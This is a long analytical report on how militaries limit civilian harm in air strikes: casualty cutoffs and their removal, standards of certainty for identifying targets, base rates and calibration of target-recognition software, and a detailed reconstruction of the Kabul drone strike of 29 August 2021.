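A cutoff also does nothing if nobody makes a proper estimate. In 2003 the US launched fifty urgent air strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of its targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes and found they had killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source told the group that Central Command had not made adequate estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was no time.

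### The removal in 2018

The 2015 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's method still called the cutoff the primary decision aid at Level 5, but the cutoff was gone by 2021. A Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the military stopped using cutoff values in 2018 because "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Pentagon counted the change among the lessons of the campaign against Islamic State. The newspaper quotes no Pentagon figures in support.

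People outside the Pentagon disagreed about the loss of the cutoff. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought a cutoff valuable because setting one requires discussing, before a campaign starts, how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians are safer when the cutoff is lower. That is plausible, but Mosul, the obvious case, is hard to interpret. The US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for the city, and heavy fighting in a large city would have killed more civilians under any cutoff.

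David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, objected to a cutoff of zero. The law allows some strikes that are certain to kill civilians, and he argued that a stricter rule prolongs a war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. This argument applies only to low cutoffs. Garlasco raised an objection that applies to any cutoff. He said that comparing estimates with a cutoff serves little purpose if nobody checks the estimates against actual deaths.

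Garlasco told the newspaper that "civilian harm mitigation" had replaced the cutoff. He meant a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating and paying victims, with the lessons used in later training. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued an instruction on the subject, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023). CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, found in October 2024 that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of 166 new posts and had set up a steering committee, a policy directorate and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Such staff may well improve an estimate or notice a pattern of mistakes, but the cycle Garlasco describes sets no point at which a local commander must refer a decision to a superior.

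Some form of escalation probably survived, because under the Joint Chiefs' 2018 targeting manual a strike still goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President if the expected damage exceeds criteria set for the theater. The rules of engagement for a particular operation could also contain a casualty cutoff that the general method no longer includes. The later editions of the method are classified, so outsiders can't tell what now separates "low" from "high" at Level 5.

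No casualty threshold appears to be public for the US strikes of 2025 or the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on civilian casualties, and its latest report (Department of War, 2026) still updates the figures for operations in 2018 and 2023. Even a complete count of the dead would not show how many civilian deaths a commander had authority to accept.

### One number for targets of different value

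A cutoff accounts for expected harm but leaves out military advantage, the other half of the proportionality test. Suppose the cutoff is five civilian deaths. A strike on a warehouse of spare tyres is expected to kill four civilians, and a strike on a warehouse of rockets that the enemy will fire at a city tonight is expected to kill eight. Only the first strike falls below the cutoff, although it is far more likely to be excessive.

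Defenders of the cutoff can answer that it is meant to send the decision to a more senior person when a strike may hurt many people, not to measure proportionality. Whoever then decides must weigh the advantage against the harm. The 2009 definition provides for this, and it works well for the rockets, because a more senior person will review the strike and can approve it. It does much less for the tyres. The local commander must still refuse an excessive strike, but the cutoff gives nobody else a reason to review one whose expected harm is small, even if that harm is excessive.

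One remedy is to set different cutoff values for different targets, as the US did with thirty for bin Laden and zero for a junior commander. The value then reflects the target's worth, but whoever sets it makes half of the proportionality judgement in advance, for a whole category of people, without knowing where any of them will be or what they will be doing. A commander given such a list may treat each value as the number of civilian deaths that is acceptable for killing that target.

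### A hundred strikes just under the cutoff

Suppose commanders approve 100 strikes under a cutoff of five, each with an estimate of four. Each strike counts as "low", so none has to go to a higher authority. Together the strikes are expected to kill or wound 400 civilians, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to approve that total.

The treaty rule on proportionality concerns the harm expected from "an attack", so there is no obvious legal moment for judging the 400 either. No such moment would be necessary if the strikes' military advantages added up as the casualties do, since 100 targets each worth four casualties would together be worth 400. But the advantages may not add up that way. Destroying the last few launchers might end the rocket fire, which would make those strikes worth more than the early ones. Or the enemy might replace every dead fighter within a week, and the later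 strikes would achieve almost nothing. Someone has to look at the whole campaign to know which is happening.

Some errors that are hard to see in a single strike show up in the total. Say each estimate of four casualties is typically off by four in either direction. If these errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total will typically be off by only about 40 (4 × √100), or 10 percent. But an error shared by all the estimates doesn't cancel. If the population table lists half the people who live in the area, the true total is about 800. Garlasco says that when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion, his team used historical census figures, which gave the models a built-in bias.

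Estimates may cluster just below a cutoff because analysts made the attacks safer or because they changed their assumptions. An analyst who estimates six casualties and then restricts the attack to a time when the street is empty reduces the danger to civilians. But the Joint Chiefs also let analysts base the estimate on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and note that this choice can raise or lower the result. They require only that analysts be consistent and disclose their assumptions. An analyst under pressure could use this choice to lower an estimate from six to five without making anyone safer. A chart of past estimates would show whether they cluster below the cutoff, but only comparing them with actual casualties would show why.

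A cumulative limit addresses part of this problem. With a daily limit of 40, the eleventh strike of the day would need a new decision, however small its own estimate. But the Israeli military removed its daily limit, which shows that commanders can drop such a rule in wartime.

### When software applies the number

In the written US procedure, a commander still has to decide whether to attack after a "low" result at Level 5. An autonomous weapon could instead carry the instruction "attack if the estimate is five or less, otherwise ask". At or below five, nobody would weigh the expected harm against the advantage of that particular attack. Above five, the weapon would have to reach a human, and if the enemy was jamming the radio, it would have to follow a default such as holding fire. With the radio jammed and that default in place, the cutoff would no longer prompt a person to judge the attack.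 It would work as a quota for each attack, automatically allowing up to five expected civilian deaths and forbidding any more.

The commander who activates the weapon could claim to have weighed civilian harm against military value beforehand, when choosing the cutoff for that class of target. This is reasonable for some classes, such as warships on the open sea, which are all valuable and rarely have civilians beside them. The claim is harder to defend for rocket launchers in a town, because one may be loaded and aimed while another has been broken for a month. A single cutoff is safe for the whole class only if it is no higher than the harm acceptable for its least valuable member. For the broken launcher that is probably zero, which is a reason to set the cutoff for an unsupervised weapon in a populated area at or near zero. Even a zero cutoff stops only attacks in which the weapon detects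 or predicts a bystander.

Something like an automatic allowance may already have existed while humans were still involved in strike decisions. Israeli intelligence officers described the practice to the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, and +972 shared their accounts with the Guardian. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* quotes the Guardian's report that the military applied "pre-authorised allowances" of civilian deaths to certain categories of target. According to Dawn, two of the sources put the allowance at 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative marked by Lavender, a system that lists suspected militants. One source said the army knew that a strike on a battalion commander would kill over 100 civilians.

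The Israeli military (IDF) told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and operatives, in accordance with the rules of proportionality and precautions, and that Hamas hides among civilians. It also said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) sets this statement against the press accounts. The two sides disagree about how much individual judgement preceded a strike on someone Lavender had listed, and outsiders can't settle that without the strike records.

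The casualty estimates used with such an allowance can also be unreliable. The New York Times found that the Israeli military often relied on a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching the building. Fortune (2024) relays +972's report that software often misjudged how many people were inside. A careful officer might doubt the estimate after seeing washing on the line, but a program that compares it with a cutoff of 20 will not take such signs into account unless someone has built in that check.

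A fast pace of strikes makes it tempting to let a machine compare expected civilian deaths with the cutoff. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, more than 1,000 targets were struck. If one strike in 20 had been above the cutoff, a senior officer would have received about 50 requests for approval, or one about every half hour. The military could then hire more reviewers, strike more slowly or raise the cutoff, and raising the cutoff is the easiest.

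Software could also make the cutoff stricter. Weapons that share a network can keep a running total of expected civilian deaths, which is difficult for separate headquarters working on paper. With a limit of 50 for the whole group, 12 attacks with estimates of four each would bring the total to 48, and the thirteenth would have to wait for a human to approve it. A weapon cut off from the network would need its own small share of the 50 in advance.

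Neither a running total nor a cutoff for each type of target protects a person whom the software has miscategorised. Lavender reportedly had an error rate of ten percent, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. If a man on the list is actually a civilian, killing him brings no military advantage, so the acceptable number of deaths among his neighbours is zero, whatever the cutoff for his category.

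## Positive identification and the missing number for certainty

Positive identification (PID) should keep such a man off the target list. It requires "reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 definition, that means knowing both what the object does and exactly where it is. An analyst who is sure that one of two neighbouring warehouses holds rockets, but doesn't know which, has not positively identified either.

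The Joint Chiefs blame misidentification for most collateral damage incidents, based on feedback from operations. They gave no count in 2009 or in 2015, so "most" could mean 51 percent or 95 percent. They also gave no percentage for "reasonable certainty", although they set one for wounds and another for damage to buildings.

### Who has to be certain

The 2015 edition made identification mainly the job of people other than the estimator. Under it, each regional command sets its own procedures and requirements for positive identification, and its staff must identify the target once while developing it and again before the attack. The Joint Chiefs list several kinds of evidence, including visual recognition, electronic signals, biometric data and friend-or-foe systems, which are radio devices that let friendly forces answer a challenge. These vary widely in what they can prove. For example,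 a vehicle that fails to answer the challenge is probably not friendly, but it could be a civilian vehicle such as a school bus, which wouldn't answer either.

It makes sense to leave identification to the people watching the target, who know more about it than the person estimating collateral damage. But the estimator receives only a yes or a no, so an identification the analysts are 75 percent sure of looks the same as one they are 99 percent sure of.

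The commander's certainty is usually second-hand too. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025), an article published on behalf of the ICRC, explains what commanders should understand about intelligence analysis to comply with the law, a subject it describes as seldom discussed.

### Standards of certainty and standards of doubt

Some rules state how certain an attacker must be, and others how much doubt rules out an attack. The treaty rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

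| Standard | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 50(1) | In case of doubt, consider a person a civilian | Binds 174 states, but not the US |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use | The same |
| British law of war manual | Treat a person as a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt" | Britain's reading of the treaty |
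| US positive identification | "Reasonable certainty" that the target is legitimate | Military orders and doctrine |
| US counterterrorism policy of 2013 | "Near certainty" about the target, and that no non-combatant will be hurt | Presidential policy |
| US Law of War Manual, 2023 | Presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective | The Pentagon's reading of the law |

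A literal reading of "in case of doubt" would rule out most attacks on people without uniforms, and states don't read it that way. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) went through the records of the conference that drafted the treaty and found that the delegates never settled how much doubt is too much. The delegates rejected a proposal to presume a person civilian until "his status is otherwise established", and another to presume it until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. Under Britain's manual, the rule doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

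The US military adopted positive identification (PID) for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, to turn the duty of distinction into an order soldiers could follow. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the term because "positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, while the level the law requires depends on the situation. They also object that rules of engagement sometimes use PID to require more than the law does, which can leave soldiers unsure what the law requires.

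The "near certainty" policy of 2013 applied to counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. It set the same standard for identifying the target and for avoiding harm to bystanders, whereas the ordinary US procedure estimates bystander casualties but treats identification as pass or fail. Because it was only a policy, it was easy to change. The Trump administration replaced it in 2017, the Biden administration replaced the rules again in 2022, and Trump relaxed them in 2025. No published version gives a percentage for "near certainty". It presumably means more than "reasonable certainty", but an outsider can't tell whether the two standards are 80 and 95 percent or 95 and 99.

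In the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, in a post for the Articles of War series *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, quote one of its reasons, that a presumption could encourage defenders to stop separating military objectives from civilians. The Pentagon adopted a presumption on 31 July 2023. No later revision of the manual appears to be public.

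According to a commentary in the same Articles of War series, Nasu and Watts object that the treaty's presumption applies only where doubt exists, while under the manual soldiers are to begin by treating everything around them as civilian. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) describes the change as a mistake, perhaps a well-meant one, that could endanger civilians and soldiers.

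*The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) finds that an attack seems to require the same evidence as before. The old manual already barred attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Suppose a drone crew sees a man digging beside a road. Both versions forbid an attack if the crew knows nothing else about him, but leave the decision to the commander's good faith if the crew has also watched him unload a heavy canister. Voss accepts that presuming someone is a civilian may affect how people weigh their doubts, but that is a guess about psychology that is hard to test.

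The 2023 manual still rejects any fixed standard of evidence or proof, and some doubt doesn't by itself rule out an attack. Commanders may consider the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to their own forces and the expected military advantage. The manual doesn't assign weights to these factors.

It also treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training and having a separate team challenge the identification, as voluntary. The Articles of War commentary disagrees. If a military knows that bias causes misidentification and knows how to reduce it, doing so is surely part of its legal duty to take feasible precautions. The same argument would apply to a known flaw in target-recognition software.

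### The dispute over a numerical threshold

Michael Schmitt argues against a fixed threshold in his contribution to the Articles of War series. An attacker has to weigh the risk of hitting a civilian against the value of the target, so the more valuable the target is, the more uncertainty he may accept. No single level of certainty could be right for both a rocket launcher and a supply clerk. Voss adds that commanders can't set the level before an operation, because what is reasonable depends on the details, and that the weighing is too intuitive to express in numbers.

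Requiring a number also raises practical objections. If an officer turns a blurred video, an intercepted call and a tip from an informant into "87 percent", the figure will look more exact than the evidence behind it. People may also treat a threshold as permission, as some users of the casualty cutoff did. Once an identification reaches 90 percent, they may stop looking for evidence that would lower the figure.

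Schmitt and Schauss describe a more specific scheme by Geoffrey Corn, who borrows the levels of suspicion that American courts use for police searches. Corn would require reasonable suspicion for ordinary military personnel and equipment, probable cause for objects that normally have civilian uses, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, he proposes something like clear and convincing proof. Lawyers usually understand preponderance as "more likely than not" and the two lower levels as less than that. Read as probabilities, Corn's levels would therefore allow an attack on an apparent tank that was probably something else. He may not intend this, but it is hard to tell because he gives no numbers.

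The best reason to use numbers is that people can check them afterwards. If officers record a probability of 90 percent for each of 200 identifications, about 20 should turn out to be wrong. If investigators find 60 errors, the officers were overconfident. Investigators can't check "reasonable certainty" this way because it doesn't specify how many errors to expect. People can also be sincerely certain and wrong, as the Americans were when they mistook an aid worker's car for a threat in Kabul in August 2021.

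Schmitt shows that the threshold should vary, but it can still be a number in each case. Schmitt and Schauss even write their framework as formulas, although they warn against using them for mechanical calculation.

A number for certainty is hard to avoid in an autonomous weapon. Software that classifies vehicles as targets or non-targets usually scores each one and acts on scores above a cutoff. A programmer will set that cutoff if no commander does. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that military AI is already pushing relatively indeterminate legal rules in this direction.

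The manual also requires an "honest and genuine belief" about the target, but the software has no beliefs in the relevant sense, so the requirement has to apply to people. The Articles of War commentary provisionally assigns the duty of good faith to those who buy, test, develop, activate, monitor and command such systems. They won't have seen the individual target, so their belief has to be about how often the system is right.

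### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that the target is hostile, *B* the benefit of a right strike and *C* the cost of a wrong one. (In the report's first formula, *p* was the probability of a wrong identification and *B* the number of bystanders.) Leaving bystanders aside for the moment, a strike gains *pB* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. It does more good than harm only if

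*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right strike is good, then *C* = 9*B* and the threshold is 9/10, or 90 percent. The threshold is 50 percent if the two are equal, and 99 percent if a wrong strike is 99 times as bad.

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who would strike at 90 percent certainty, but no lower, is treating a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a right one is good. Suppose "reasonable certainty" means 90 percent and "near certainty" means 99 percent. Although the two standards are only nine percentage points apart, the second gives a wrong strike eleven times as much weight as the first.

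Schmitt's point about context follows from the formula. Suppose destroying a working launcher is worth 10 units and hitting civilians by mistake does 45 units of harm. The threshold is 45/55, or about 82 percent. If there is an even chance that the launcher is too badly damaged to fire again, the expected benefit falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 90 percent. It rises further if the vehicle is large enough to be a bus full of people, because a mistake would do more harm.

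Harm to bystanders raises the threshold as well, because they die whether or not the identification is right. If *D* is the cost of their expected deaths, the rule becomes

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

With *B* at 10, *C* at 90 and *D* at 5, the required certainty is 95 percent instead of 90. Once *D* reaches *B*, no level of certainty is enough. By this reasoning, an analyst who finds a family next door has more reason to check the target's identity. The US method does not link the casualty estimate to the certainty that PID requires.

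The simple rule compares striking with letting the target go, but often a crew can also wait. Let *B* be 1 and *C* be 9, and suppose the crew is 92 percent sure, just above the threshold. Striking now is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 9, or 0.20. If another ten minutes of watching would settle the question completely, but with a 20 percent chance that the vehicle gets away, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Waiting is better unless the chance of escape is above about 78 percent. A weapon that fires as soon as its score passes the threshold would lose the benefit of waiting, and would probably also fall short of the duty to take feasible steps to verify the target.

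If the target is valuable enough, the formula sets the threshold lower than the law accepts. With a benefit ten times the harm of a mistake, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 9 percent, and troops could attack people who were very likely civilians. Adil Haque's proposal, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, prevents this by setting a minimum. The attacker must be reasonably convinced that a person is a combatant, and the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against. Above that minimum, Haque lets the required certainty vary. A reasonable belief may be enough for an insurgent leader if there is no chance to learn more, while a member who does only minor office work may require near certainty. The formula is safest when used in the same way, only to raise the required certainty above the legal minimum.

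### What a classifier's accuracy means

Suppose a commander sets the threshold at 90 percent and receives a weapon that detects 90 percent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The weapon searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, 10 of them hostile.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian | 10 | 980 | 990 |
| Total | 19 | 981 | 1,000 |

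The table rounds 1 percent of 990, which is 9.9, to 10. Only 9 of the 19 flagged vehicles are hostile, or about 47 percent. If the weapon attacked everything it flagged, more than half its attacks would hit civilians. Yet it classifies almost 99 percent of all vehicles correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise that figure, even though a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 percent correctly.

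Hostile vehicles make up only 1 percent of those in the area, a share statisticians call the base rate. Civilian vehicles are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high detection rate among the hostile ones. Better detection hardly helps, since finding all ten hostile vehicles would only raise the hostile share of flagged vehicles to 10 in 20. To reach 90 percent with nine detections, the weapon could make only one false alarm among the 990 civilian vehicles, an error rate of about 0.1 percent.

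The same weapon would do much better where more of the vehicles are hostile. If 500 of 1,000 vehicles on a stretch of front were hostile, it would flag 450 of them and 5 civilian ones, so about 99 percent of its attacks would be right. To meet a 90 percent threshold, at least about 9 percent of the vehicles in the area must be hostile. The share of its attacks that are on civilian vehicles therefore depends on the area the commander chooses, and a certificate with a single accuracy figure doesn't show this.

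The base rate can also fall during an operation because the weapon succeeds. If it destroys nine of the ten hostile vehicles, there may be only one among the 1,000 vehicles that drive through the next day. Only about one flagged vehicle in 12 will then be hostile, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a radio-signal sensor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the camera, and the weapon attacks only when both identify a vehicle as hostile. On average it would attack 8.1 of the 10 hostile vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so almost 99 percent of its attacks would be right. But if the second check is another camera, and a truck carrying irrigation pipes looks like a launcher on both, the second check may add almost nothing. A human who checks the picture after seeing the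 software's label may also add almost nothing.

Human analysts have to deal with base rates too. In most places, nearly all the people who dig beside roads are farmers or repair crews. An analyst who asks only whether a man looks like someone burying a bomb ignores how many innocent people look the same. The rates used here are invented, and only measurement can show how often analysts and software actually misidentify targets.

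### Confidence scores and calibration

Image-recognition software commonly attaches a confidence score to each label, such as "launcher, 0.90". Reading this score as a 90 percent probability and comparing it with the threshold is correct only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the vehicles it labels "launcher" with a score of 0.90 really are launchers. People have to check calibration against known cases, and a model that is calibrated in one place may not be in another.

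Suppose engineers calibrate a model on a test range with equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks, where a score of 0.90 is nine times as common among launchers as among trucks. The military then uses the model in an area with 99 ordinary trucks for every launcher. For every nine launchers with that score, there will be 99 trucks with it, so the probability that such a vehicle is a launcher is 9/108, or about 8 percent. To be 90 percent sure in the new area, the weapon would need a score of about 0.999.

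This correction is easy if someone knows the local base rate, but in a war that rate is often a guess. The correction also assumes that launchers and trucks look the same in both places. Dust, snow, camouflage or an unfamiliar make of truck can change the scores in ways the correction can't fix. Many models also divide all of the probability among the categories they have learned. If "drilling rig" isn't one of them, the model may label a drilling rig a launcher with a high score.

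A confidence score can be right on average but far too high for one kind of vehicle. Suppose 100 vehicles each score 0.90 as launchers, and 90 of them are launchers. Eighty are long flatbeds, all of them launchers, and the other 20 look like water tankers, but only 10 of those are disguised launchers. The score matches the overall rate, but an attack on one of the apparent tankers has an even chance of killing a civilian driver. To find the error, the engineers would need to check the tankers separately, which means they would first have to suspect that tankers were a problem.

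To calibrate a model for the place where it will be used, someone has to find out what the vehicles it flagged there actually were. Before an operation, analysts can run the software on live video with no weapon attached and compare its labels with other intelligence. They need evidence that the software didn't use, because otherwise they may repeat its mistakes and record them as correct answers. Once attacks begin, calibration depends on investigations of who died. The Pentagon had built up a staff for this kind of work, but Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the US military has since gutted its civilian harm programme. They also report that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

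## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family. Outsiders learned more about this misidentification than they usually do, because journalists in the city quickly contradicted the official story and two generals later explained in public what the strike team had believed and why.

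The strike came in the last days of the US evacuation from Kabul airport. On 26 August a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at one of the airport's gates. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, later said in a briefing that in the 36 hours before the strike, leaders at the airport and the strike cell (the team running the drones) received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks by rocket, suicide vest and car bomb (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of it was corroborating and some conflicting, and it repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

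The best lead was a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K planners. As many as six Reaper drones were watching it on the morning of 29 August when a white Corolla pulled in at 8:52. The cell followed the car for eight hours.

### How ordinary errands became evidence

The table follows McKenzie's timeline. Most of the innocent explanations come from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a critical essay that draws on reporting by the New York Times and the Washington Post.

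| Time | What the drones showed | What the cell made of it | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men stop at the suspect compound and receive a bag | Contact with ISIS-K, and a bag like the one used in the airport bombing | Ahmadi's boss handed him a laptop bag |
| 9:35 | Three men enter a building | The cell did not recognise the place | They had arrived at the aid group's office |
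| 11:19 | The men unload bags and jugs | A match with new intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies | Aid workers were unloading a car at work |
| 2:00 to 3:47 | Several men load the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home, where the supply was erratic |
| 4:51 | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport and a man walks up to it | A bomb within reach of the airport, and a co-conspirator | Ahmadi was home, and his cousin came out |

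One official told Central Command's investigators that the men had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this contributed to the decision to strike. But people also lift full water containers carefully. Airwars (2023), which monitors civilian deaths from air strikes, found the official's statement in the investigation file.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn and blamed much of the error on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence the same way. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes him as saying that once analysts think a person is suspicious, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens".

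Some invented numbers show how quickly analysts can become too confident when they overrate weak evidence. Suppose that a white Corolla leaving the compound has a 5 percent chance of being the bomb car, which is odds of 1 to 19. The analysts then see five suspicious acts on the drone video. Each act should multiply the odds by how many times as common it is among bombers as among other drivers. Many people carry bags and jugs and run errands, so suppose this ratio is 1.2 for each act. Five acts then multiply the odds by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the probability rises from 5 percent to about 12 percent. If the analysts instead treat each act as four times as common among bombers, they multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and become 98 percent sure from the same video.

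Even the ratio of 1.2 may be too high, because multiplying the ratios assumes that the acts are independent. A working day at an aid office explains the passengers, the jugs and the bags. If that explanation is right for one of them, it is probably right for the others, so the five acts together should count as little more evidence than one.

A stricter standard of certainty would not necessarily have helped. McKenzie believed that the cell had reached "reasonable certainty", and he expected future strikes in Afghanistan to need more. But analysts who are wrongly 98 percent sure would meet a 95 percent threshold as easily as a 90 percent one. Waiting did not help either, because eight hours of watching made the analysts more sure of the wrong answer. In the previous section's example, by contrast, ten more minutes of watching were enough to identify the vehicle.

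McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike", but in the same briefing he spoke of extreme time pressure. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the cell had most of a day to watch the car but few ways to check what it saw. No Americans or people working for them were on the ground outside the airport.

It is still unclear where the first mistake occurred. McKenzie maintained that the compound was an ISIS-K site, because rockets were fired from it at the airport the next day, and that only the car was wrong. General Said put the mistake a step earlier. In Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, he says he has "no reason to question the intelligence" but doubts how the cell matched it to a particular house and car. According to Just Security, the New York Times later reported that the military still didn't know where the building in the intelligence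 was. If so, the cell was probably wrong before the Corolla appeared, and the 5 percent in the example is far too high.

According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, General Said also told reporters that the cell never tracked the Corolla the intelligence was about. While the drones followed an aid worker on his errands, any real car bomb could drive around the city untracked.

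### The people in the courtyard

The Corolla backed into the courtyard at 4:51 and the missile hit it at 4:53. McKenzie said that the commander of the strike cell had the authority to order the strike, but according to Janes, General Chris Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, approved it.

The strike cell had tried to protect bystanders. It waited to fire until the car was stationary, and it used a single Hellfire missile fuzed to explode inside the vehicle. Collateral damage estimation (CDE) encourages restrictions of this kind. But the car was stationary because its driver had come home, and The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) describes his children running out to greet him as the missile struck.

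The cell had reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it, and taken both for enemies. In the report's first formula, *T* was 2 and *B*, the expected number of bystander deaths, was zero. The strike killed three men and seven children. CIVIC (2021) published their names and ages. Three were Ahmadi's children, Zamir, Faisal and Farzad, aged 20, 16 and 10. Five others were between two and seven years old.

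The cell misidentified two of the ten civilians it killed and did not detect the other eight. Even if it had been right that Ahmadi was a bomber, those eight would probably still have died. Avoiding either error could have saved them, because the cell would not have fired if it had recognized that Ahmadi was not a bomber, and it would presumably have waited if it had seen the children.

General Said's investigators found that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, about when the car arrived. According to Just Security, he later told the New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults nine seconds before launch. According to CNN's account, carried in ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle*, the operators watched the courtyard for as long as four or five minutes while one child parked the car and others sat in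 it or stood nearby. If that is right, the "adult male" in the car may have been a child.

General Said thought that missing the child was understandable. Lambert (2021), in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, quotes him: "It is 100% not obvious. You have to be looking for it." He said this in defence of the cell, but if a child is that hard to see, somebody should have had the job of looking. Just Security asks why, after two decades of strikes that killed children, the cell had nobody trained and assigned to look for them.

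Central Command's investigation gives another reason for the miscount. The command released 66 partly redacted pages of it to the New York Times under freedom of information law, and the newspaper published them in early 2023. According to a passage quoted by Airwars, "trees and courtyard overhang limited visibility angles". The operators could see the trees but not the people under them, so their count covered only part of the courtyard, and the commander needed to know how large the hidden part was.

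The full CDE method avoids this problem at Level 5, where analysts take the number of people from a table for the type of place instead of relying on seeing them. Suppose that 1,500 square feet of a family home lay within the missile's reach. At the invented daytime density used earlier, four people per 1,000 square feet, and with a casualty factor of 1.0, the estimate would have been six casualties. No public document shows that the cell made such an estimate. The cell was acting in self-defence, which the method does not restrict.

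The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports, from the released pages, that six of nine witnesses learned almost at once that the strike might have killed civilians. Another witness heard this after about 20 minutes, and one was told after about 25 minutes that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard when the strike was taken". Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead. That day, a Central Command spokesman said publicly that there were "no indications" of civilian casualties, although the command was looking into the possibility. McKenzie acknowledged the ten deaths on 17 September.

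### What others knew, and what the fireball seemed to prove

Some of the missing information existed elsewhere. CNN and the New York Times reported that CIA analysts had seen signs of children before launch. The analysts were not sitting with the strike cell, and their warning arrived too late. In Just Security's view, General Said confirmed this as far as secrecy allowed, and the late warning would explain why he listed communication breakdowns among the causes.

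The aid office, which belonged to the US-based group Nutrition and Education International, was a similar case. The military had been in Kabul for twenty years and might have been expected to know the address. Either nobody had recorded the office as a civilian place, or the record never reached the people watching the video. An entry on the no-strike list would have shown the cell that its suspect had spent much of the day at an aid organisation, though it would not have protected Ahmadi's car in the street.

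The missile hit the car the cell had chosen and exploded as intended, but the fireball that followed was much larger than a Hellfire should produce. U.S. Central Command (2021) announced "substantial and powerful subsequent explosions" the same day, and officials concluded that the car had been full of explosives. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still considered that a reasonable conclusion and called the strike "righteous".

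Central Command later decided that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caught fire, though it could not rule out a small amount of explosives. Civilian experts consulted by newspapers had doubted the official version within a couple of days, because the nearby trees still had leaves and the surrounding walls were standing, which would be unusual after a car bomb. As it had with the water jugs, the military misread something ordinary, in this case a household gas fire, because it expected a bomb.

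### One unusual day or a faulty method

General Said reconstructed the events independently of the earlier reviews and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, a short public fact sheet. He found that "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" had led to the deaths, but found no violation of the law of war. He accepted that everyone involved had sincerely believed the car was a threat. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, CBS News reported. Said's full report and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) remain classified.

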